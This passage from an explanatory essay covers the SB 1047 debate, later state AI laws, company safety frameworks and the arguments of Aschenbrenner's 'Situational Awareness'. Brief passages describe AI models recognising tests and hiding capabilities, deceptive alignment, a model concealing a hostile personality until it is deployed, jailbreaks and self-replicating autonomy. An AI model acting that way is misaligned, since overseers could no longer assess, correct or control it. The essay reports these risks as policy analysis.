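Critics warned that the bill would do severe harm to start-ups and university research. Mowshowitz answered that neither trains models on the scale the bill covers, and that anyone who could pay for such a training run could also afford the paperwork. He accepted that smaller companies might reach the threshold in a few years, as equally capable models became cheaper to train, but he saw no reason to exempt those models because they would be just as dangerous.

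Dean Ball defended his criticism of the bill in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was answering an earlier post by Mowshowitz and an earlier version of the bill, but most of his argument still applied in May. Ball favoured reporting requirements for frontier models but worried about where this law would lead. Mowshowitz had named Mistral alongside Meta as a company that might one day have to comply, and Ball pointed out that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

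Ball also insisted on reading the law as written. Mowshowitz had argued that officials and courts apply laws with common sense, and that everyone would be in jail if they enforced every law to the letter. Ball replied that this raises the question of who exercises that discretion. He argued that American agencies often stretch their powers, political pressure affects whom they pursue, and a young company can go bankrupt before a court narrows the law in its favour.

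Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed about the risk of perjury charges. Ball warned that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe risked four years in jail, though he doubted that an uncertain prediction could count as knowingly false. Mowshowitz replied that perjury means lying, not making a mistake, and that prosecutors rarely charge even liars. He counted 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. The legal definition is a good answer to the fear of jail for honest errors, but the statistics are a weaker one because a hostile official could use a rarely brought charge selectively.

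Ball was plainly right that the bill imposed duties before training began, which Mowshowitz had denied. In the text Ball quoted, the duties a developer had to meet "before initiating training" included cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and compliance with guidance.

### Would it ban open models?

SB 1047's shutdown rule applied only to copies of a model under the developer's control, so it did not make open weights illegal. Many opponents believed it did, since nobody can switch off copies that strangers have downloaded. Mowshowitz thought exempting those copies was bad for safety, because they might be the ones most in need of a shutdown.

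The duty to prevent misuse was a harder problem for open models. Anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune away a model's safeguards, so the developer would have to show that the model was safe without them. Ball argued that, as a result, probably no one could lawfully publish future foundation models, the large models on which others build. If so, the freedom to modify them would be worth little.

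Mowshowitz conceded much of this. If models kept improving and nobody found a way to make open weights safe, the bill could cap the abilities of open models at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models might escape the cap. He thought that was the right result, because a developer should not publish a model that anyone can cheaply make catastrophically dangerous. The critic Nick Moran compared the rule to banning the sale of blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in them. Mowshowitz answered that most of the work of making a dangerous book is writing the words. When a small fine-tune is enough to turn a model into a weapons expert, the original developer has done most of the work.

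Closed models had a similar problem, since users can "jailbreak" them, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Jessica Taylor therefore doubted that any developer could honestly promise safety. Mowshowitz thought developers should assume that users would break the safeguards, and test the model without them. He believed he could already give reasonable assurance for every public model of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. If a later model failed, its developer would have to change its plans.

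He listed other drawbacks. Companies would spend money on lawyers and documentation. Some models might do more good than harm and still fail the test. Regulators might expand the rules unwisely, and the bill might take the place of a better one. He also worried that the bill was too weak, since a company's good faith would make it hard for the state to win a case.

### Two flaws he wanted fixed

Mowshowitz found two serious mistakes in the bill's drafting. One was that the definition of a derivative model set no limit on further training. If a company trained Llama 3 with another 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the bill's threshold, until it reached the level of GPT-5, Meta would be responsible for the result instead of the company that did nearly all the work. He proposed making the second company responsible once it used 25% as much compute as the original training or 10²⁶ FLOP, whichever was lower.

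The bill also used the wrong baseline for judging harm. A capability counted as hazardous if the harm would be significantly more difficult "without access to a covered model". If all the best models were covered, this could include ordinary help, such as running the payroll of a company that later built a bomb. Testing only whether the criminal needed this particular model would not work either, because two developers of equally dangerous models could each say the criminal could have used the other's. Mowshowitz wanted to compare the model with covered models known to be safe.

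He also wanted clearer wording on which harms counted. Quintin Pope had noted that cybercrime cost about $12.5 billion in 2023. If 5% of criminals used the best open model, they would cause more than $500 million of damage with it each year, even if it gave them no extra help. Mowshowitz thought the text already excluded such cases, because ordinary fraud is not an attack on critical infrastructure, but he was willing to make the exclusion explicit.

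Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, made a more general objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if lawmakers made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, the manufacturers would close or build motors too weak to be useful, and the public would lose useful products along with dangerous ones. Ng therefore wanted to regulate applications, where regulators can judge the risks of a particular product. He added that nobody knows how to build an AI model that people cannot adapt to harmful uses.

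Ng's analogy is a good objection to the faulty baseline, under which a developer might have been held responsible for a model's general usefulness. It is weaker when a model supplies expertise that a weapon-maker lacks, since nobody learns to build a bomb from a motor. Mowshowitz's main reply to proposals like Ng's was that rules on use come too late for catastrophes. Once the weights are public, a government can only punish people afterwards or watch everyone closely enough to stop them. This reply doesn't settle how soon models will have such dangerous abilities, which was the real disagreement between him and the bill's opponents.

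### The June amendments

The California Senate passed the bill on 21 May, and Wiener amended it in June. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz welcomed most of the changes. A model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original computing power now counted as a new model, and the original developer was not responsible for it. Harm was now measured against a world without models that failed to qualify for the exemption, which addressed his other main complaint. Under the new text, "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty.

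Mowshowitz disliked the change to the threshold. A covered model now had to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP *and* more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The new text also dropped the alternative test, which was based on matching 2024 performance. The old text would have covered more models as training methods improved, whereas the new one would cover fewer over time because $100 million would buy more computing power.

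Mowshowitz quoted a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10²⁶ FLOP cost $70 million. At that price, a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $84 million, so the May text of the bill covered it but the June text did not. Clark's estimate for rented A100s, an older type of chip, was $110 million, which would raise the model's cost to $132 million and bring it under the June text too. Developers were to make their own reasonable assessment of the market price, so they could dispute whether the bill covered a model near the threshold.

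A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million to train at Clark's lower price, and the May and June texts both covered it. If another company fine-tuned it using 20% as much computing power as the original training, the original developer stayed responsible under either text. At 30%, the original developer stayed responsible under the May text, but the June text shifted responsibility to the other company.

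Mowshowitz wrote that the word "and" made his heart sink, but he did not expect it to matter much, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and smaller ones could probably have claimed the exemption anyway. The change also gave him a simpler answer to critics, since a company that spends $100 million on one model is hardly small.

### The opposition in June

The amendments did not satisfy the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, called both thresholds flawed because they applied to models and not to the people misusing them. He wanted no liability for model developers. He argued that AI gives attackers more speed and scale, but that the attacks themselves, such as phishing and deepfakes, are familiar. He considered fears of AI going rogue mostly science fiction, and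 thought the government should pursue the attackers and invest in defences.

Midha also argued that developers cannot prove a negative, and compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer liable when a driver modifies the car and crashes. He said large companies could afford lawyers to interpret the rules in their favour. He predicted that founders would move elsewhere, open-source research would collapse, and America would slow itself down while its adversaries kept going.

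Some of Midha's objections no longer applied to the amended bill. He said that a fixed FLOP threshold would soon cover smaller developers as algorithms improved, but the June version had removed the clause that would have caused this. He asked whether the $100 million included salaries and data, and the amendment counted only the cost of computing power. The bill also required reasonable assurance, not proof. But his case against liability for developers did not depend on these details, and amending the bill could not resolve it. If the worst that AI can do is make familiar crimes faster, a law aimed at mass casualties has drawbacks and almost no benefits.

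From the New World, a newsletter opposed to the bill, reported that more than 140 start-ups had signed a letter against it led by the start-up investor Y Combinator, and that the AI Alliance, a group of companies and university labs, had published its own statement of opposition. Mowshowitz still wrote in *AI #68* that the debate over the amended bill was modestly better than he had expected.

Meta and Google also wrote to lawmakers against the bill, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted Google's warning that California would become "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Mowshowitz later cited their opposition as evidence against the claim that the bill favoured big companies. The bill exempted nearly all of their smaller rivals, which weakens the objection that a large company can oppose a law that would hurt its smaller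 rivals even more.

### The Senate's roadmap

Wiener told Mowshowitz that he would still welcome a good federal law that overrode his own. On 15 May a bipartisan group of US senators, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, had published a roadmap for AI policy after nine forums with outside experts. Its main proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation.

In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, Mowshowitz was cautiously optimistic about the senators' report. The senators encouraged Congress to judge AI systems by what they can do rather than what their developers intend, and to work out when developers should have to test a model before release. They also raised the possibility of restricting exports of powerful models, and even of classifying some as state secrets. Mowshowitz noticed that the words "existential" and "catastrophic" each appeared only once, in an appendix,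 but he thought the report included the most important safety proposals under other names. The economist Tyler Cowen had cited the report as evidence that the AI safety movement was dead.

Mowshowitz worried that the senators trusted tests too much. Testers might miss an ability that appears only with better instructions or a little fine-tuning, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. He also told small companies that they were afraid of the wrong law, because SB 1047 would not apply to their products but a federal duty to take "reasonable steps" to protect children would.

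Few others were so positive. Miller and Hendrix (2024) titled their article *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Mowshowitz noted that the senators were only encouraging other committees to consider things, and he expected a series of separate bills rather than one large one. According to Fortune (2024), by July Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the elections. This made it harder to argue that California should wait for Congress.

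### The August compromise and the veto

Wiener amended the bill again in August, largely as Anthropic had suggested. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, to publish their safety plans with redactions, and to undergo yearly audits. It would have given legal force to the kind of safety plan that some companies had adopted voluntarily.

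The limit on fine-tuning also changed, to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million. In the earlier example, a company fine-tuning with 20% of the original computing power would use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spend $28 million. It would therefore become responsible for the new model, whereas in June it would not have.

Large fines now required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $140 million model, that means up to $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for later ones. These fines are small compared with a $500 million disaster, though the developer could also have to pay damages. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, saw this as a big compromise. He called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" and expected it to work mainly through publicity, because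 outsiders could read a company's plan and victims could use it in court.

OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support an identical federal law, or whether its real objection was something else.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, he said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

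In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated reason for the veto. Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and would have been even less likely to sign a stricter one. Mowshowitz suspected lobbying and political calculation, though he acknowledged that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful. He also pointed out that the share prices of Nvidia and other AI companies barely moved after the veto, which is what you would expect if the bill had never threatened the industry. However, investors may have already expected the veto.

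Mowshowitz feared that California would now regulate particular uses of AI, which would burden the start-ups and academics that SB 1047 had exempted and do nothing about models that were dangerous in themselves. Ball was also alarmed by such rules. Mowshowitz warned that the bill's opponents would regret their victory, but he thought Newsom might still change his mind.

### What the later laws kept

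Newsom did sign another bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California praised its "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The new law still used computing power to determine which models it covered, an approach Mowshowitz had feared California would abandon. It was also less strict than SB 1047, which he had thought nobody would improve on.

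The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compared SB 53 with SB 1047. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and the requirements for published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It dropped the requirements for a shutdown capability, the duties before training and the yearly audits. Companies got 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours, and fines were capped at $1 million per violation. The strictest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But SB 53 had no minimum training cost, so the $84 million model that fell outside SB 1047 in June 2024 would count as a frontier model, and its developer would have to publish a report on it before release.

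New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that takes effect in January 2027 is closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, but keeps SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois brought back the audits with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and requires them from 2028. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

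## What did Mowshowitz think of company pledges and a government race to superintelligence?

SB 1047 would have legally required safety plans, but in May 2024 they were still voluntary. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May, and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May. Mowshowitz was glad to see companies write plans, but he thought the plans were thin and doubted that every company would follow its own.

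Two weeks later Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, published a very different response to the same danger. He expected the American government to take charge of the leading labs and keep them ahead of China.

### The promises made in Seoul

The signatories of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk the company would find intolerable unless it could reduce them, and explain how the company would reduce the risks and what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could bring the risk back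 below the threshold.

That last promise was weaker than it sounds, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The companies were to seek advice from their home governments only "as appropriate", and the text set no penalty for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz described international coordination, Seoul included, as slow but moving forward.

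According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed safety policies. Google DeepMind's was the newest, and Mowshowitz reviewed it in June.

### How Google DeepMind's framework worked

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented the framework as a way to deal with risks that future models might bring. Google DeepMind (2024) defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. A model would reach the first autonomy level, for example, if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

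Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests included early warnings so that the company could prepare before a model reached a critical level. The precautions were security to stop anyone stealing the weights and limits on what users could get a released model to do. If a model reached a critical level before the precautions were ready, the company would pause.

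Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and OpenAI at every twofold increase. Scaling up to a hundred times the effective compute of the last model would therefore involve two rounds of tests at Google DeepMind, three at Anthropic and six at OpenAI. Wider gaps between tests are safe only if abilities grow smoothly, and Mowshowitz did not trust that they would.

In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, Mowshowitz thanked DeepMind for publishing anything, since outsiders can criticise and improve a written plan. He liked that the framework included machine-learning research and covered all of Google, whereas OpenAI's framework did not cover Microsoft, which received all of OpenAI's models.

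His objections were more serious. The framework dealt only with people misusing a model and left misaligned AI for later. It listed levels of precaution without specifying which level each danger called for, so he thought the actual plan was missing. He also found some thresholds alarmingly high. He considered the first autonomy level already an emergency, and joked that the second level for machine-learning research was the singularity. He agreed with the title of Zach Stein-Perlman's review, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, and repeated Stein-Perlman's observation that the document never used the word "commit".

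Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's written framework would be pretty good if the company followed its spirit, but after OpenAI broke a promise to provide computing power, he saw no reason to expect that it would. OpenAI had also released GPT-4o without publishing the model's risk scorecard.

### What the companies did next

Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. This version added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, filling part of the gap that had bothered Mowshowitz. The UK government added more companies as signatories the same week.

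METR knew of twelve companies with published policies at the end of 2025, fewer than had signed in Seoul. Google had published one, but in August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety tests.

Since January 2026 California's SB 53 has obliged the largest developers to publish a framework, though they still choose their own thresholds.

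Aschenbrenner thought such policies were useful mainly as warning lights. He told Dwarkesh Patel that once the lights flashed and AI could do a researcher's job, it would be time to go ahead. Mowshowitz replied that people would then ignore the lights and die.

### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published his essays, "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", on the day Patel released their interview. Axios called the 165 pages speculative but useful as a synthesis of high-level talk in Silicon Valley (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Mowshowitz wrote three posts about the essays: a collection of quotations, his notes on the interview, and a response that divided the argument into five parts.

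The argument starts with Aschenbrenner's forecast, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, that it was "strikingly plausible" AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Developers had been increasing the computing power of their largest training runs about threefold a year, and better algorithms had brought a similar gain. Together, these gains multiply to roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner thought spending on computers might grow faster than the trend, and his headline estimate for 2023 to 2027 was about 100,000-fold.

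He expected this to produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He also counted on "unhobbling", which meant giving a model tools and time to reason so that it can use abilities it already has. He considered a shortage of text the most serious obstacle. Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a cleaned-up copy of much of the internet held about 30 trillion. But he expected researchers to find ways for models to learn more from less text. He thought AI systems would then do the research themselves, compress decades of progress into a year, and soon produce superintelligence.

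In the second part, he treated alignment as a hard but ordinary engineering problem. Developers would add "side constraints", such as rules against lying or fraud, and use the automated researchers to work out how to control their more capable successors. A lead of a year or two over rivals would give developers time to do this carefully.

The third and fourth parts concern electricity and security. Training would need data centres costing $100 billion and perhaps $1 trillion. He wanted America to run them on natural gas and build them at home, because a dictatorship that hosted them could seize the computers or steal the weights. He also thought foreign spies could already steal easily from the American labs, in which case America had no lead to protect.

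He expected superintelligence to decide any military contest, even one against a nuclear power. He thought that once governments understood this, America would combine its labs into a national effort, "the Project", run as a partnership between companies and the state. He saw no hope of a treaty with China until America was clearly winning, because either side could gain too much by cheating.

Aschenbrenner reviewed a draft of Mowshowitz's response and confirmed that he was not calling for America to win the race at any cost, though his argument is easy to read that way. After their exchange, Mowshowitz restated Aschenbrenner's position roughly as follows. Superintelligence is coming, and a close race to build it would almost certainly end badly. A rival's victory would also be very bad. To avoid a close race, the government must take over the American effort, at least loosely, and secure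 it. America can then spend its lead on safety and negotiate from strength.

### Where they agreed

Mowshowitz thought there was a 95% chance that the labs' security was inadequate. He wanted the government to insist on better protection and help provide it, even if AGI was far away. He also pointed out that a lab gains little by improving its software faster if China can steal the result.

He was nearly as convinced about electricity, giving a 90% chance that natural gas could supply the data centres. He thought America badly needed faster permits for new power plants in any case. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he was not eager for more computing power, but he would rather have it in America than in the Gulf.

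### How likely was the forecast?

Mowshowitz gave an 85% chance that trends in inputs, meaning spending on computing and how accurately models predict text, would hold for a while. He gave about a 50% chance that abilities would follow roughly as Aschenbrenner expected, and stressed that he had little confidence in that number. If they did, he gave a 90% chance that the world would transform rapidly and a 90% chance that bottlenecks other than power would not hold this back for long.

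Multiplying these four numbers gives about 34%. Mowshowitz did not do this calculation, and it is only an illustration, since he warned that his estimates were loose and inconsistent with each other. It also has no deadline, whereas Aschenbrenner named 2027. Still, it shows how someone could agree with most of the steps but doubt the whole argument. The 50% step lowers the result most, since the other three multiply to about 69%.

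Other critics attacked the same step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to the labels beside the straight line on Aschenbrenner's graph, though not to the line itself, because nobody knew how far along it human-level research lay. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, argued that GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than a high-school student but less ability to reason about new things than a preschooler. Aschenbrenner had himself called the comparison flawed, but he needed something like it to derive a date from computing power.

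### Alignment as ordinary engineering

Mowshowitz gave only a 20% chance that alignment was an ordinary engineering problem and a 5% chance that side constraints would be enough for superintelligence. He thought people would have to solve alignment on the first try, without knowing in advance which model would be dangerous.

In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he explained why a lead over China might not help. An extra year would be unnecessary if alignment is easy, and would not be enough if it is so hard that the researchers would fool themselves. The lead matters only if the difficulty falls in between, where more experiments reliably bring a solution closer. He granted that this middle case was possible, and guessed that a well-resourced project would have a 40% chance of success with several years to spare, but 10% with little time and no solution already in hand.

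He was especially suspicious of asking AI systems to do the alignment research, since people would have to trust the systems before they knew how to make them trustworthy. Richard Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's, described a possible failure in which a model develops a second, hostile personality in training, hides it, and reveals it only after the lab has put the model to work on its own servers.

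Mowshowitz also worried that if every company and country had an obedient superintelligence, those that let it make more decisions would outcompete those that kept people involved. Aschenbrenner trusted courts, Congress and the Constitution to keep order, but Mowshowitz asked why they would still be able to check whoever controlled the superintelligence. I think this is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, though it applies equally to a private lab's.

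### Did there have to be a race?

Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner gave up too easily on reaching an agreement with China. Data centres are large and use enormous amounts of power, so each side might be able to check whether the other was cheating. Mowshowitz gave at least even odds that a stable agreement was possible in theory. He also thought a future under the Chinese government would be much less bad than one in which humanity lost control.

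Mowshowitz traced part of the disagreement to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Under causal decision theory, you treat the other side's choice as fixed and ask what your own action will cause. Under functional decision theory, you ask what your way of reasoning should recommend, given that others may reason the same way. He argued that Aschenbrenner used causal decision theory, which makes a race look unavoidable, and never asked whether that kind of thinking caused the race.

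To test this with invented numbers, suppose a government values racing alone at 4, both sides holding back at 3, both racing at 1, and being the only one to hold back at 0. Whatever the other side does, racing scores one point more, so two causal reasoners both race and get 1 each. If they reason alike and know it, they can both hold back and get 3. But this works only if their choices really are linked, and with these numbers the chance that the other side's choice matches yours has to exceed two-thirds. Rival governments that work in secret and decide by committee would have trouble meeting that condition.

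The result changes more if winning is less attractive. Suppose unsafe AI makes racing alone worth only 2. A causal reasoner who expects the other side to hold back will now hold back too, because mutual restraint is worth 3. The two sides then need trust and inspections, but no unusual decision theory. So Mowshowitz's case for cooperation depends more on his pessimism about alignment than on decision theory.

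Mowshowitz's argument about the effect of Aschenbrenner's essays was stronger. He argued that Chinese officials could read them and would learn that America's secrets were easy to steal and that a prominent American thought cooperation was hopeless. Aschenbrenner told Patel that this was a difficult trade-off, but that China already knew much of it and America needed to wake up.

Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about whether governments would understand the stakes in time. Both cited Covid, Aschenbrenner because the American government eventually took drastic measures and Mowshowitz because it took them too late. Mowshowitz gave at most a 70% chance that both governments would understand in time if AI advanced on Aschenbrenner's schedule. David Manheim, another critic, found it odd to expect a government to be alert enough to take over the labs but not to notice that it might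 lose control of what they built.

Mowshowitz admitted that he had no good alternative. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's research institute, proposed an international ban on building AI smarter than people, which Aschenbrenner considered impractical. Mowshowitz observed that each man might be right to criticize the other's plan, and that if so, everyone would probably die.

### The investment fund

Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* noted. One reader asked Mowshowitz whether Aschenbrenner was simply trying to make money. Mowshowitz replied that his private exchanges with Aschenbrenner had convinced him that money was not the only motive, though he did not deny that it was one.

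Readers could not check that impression. Another reader offered better evidence by pointing out that Aschenbrenner had turned down nearly $1 million in OpenAI equity because he would not sign the exit documents. This makes greed a poor explanation of his career, but he still has a reason to sound sure of rapid progress because his fund bets on it. Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner exaggerated his confidence and patriotism in places, partly to impress investors and national-security officials. Mowshowitz also feared that the fund might make the situation worse.

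### The forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year left to run, and it looks much better than it did in 2024. That year, a prediction market Mowshowitz had set up gave a 33% chance of an AI able to step into a remote worker's job by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

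One of the input trends has accelerated. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR used that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This supports the claim to which Mowshowitz gave 85%. It is weaker evidence for the claim to which he gave 50%, because better prediction does not directly show that a model can do research.

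The evidence on that question is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But the following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. These reports don't yet show AI replacing the researchers who come up with the ideas.

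Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have held up less well. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected a security response, but Dubach pointed to commercial deals and looser export controls. No government project has taken over the leading American labs. Dubach also judged that research on deceptive AI behaviour had weakened the case for the essays' optimism about safety, the point on which Mowshowitz had disagreed most.
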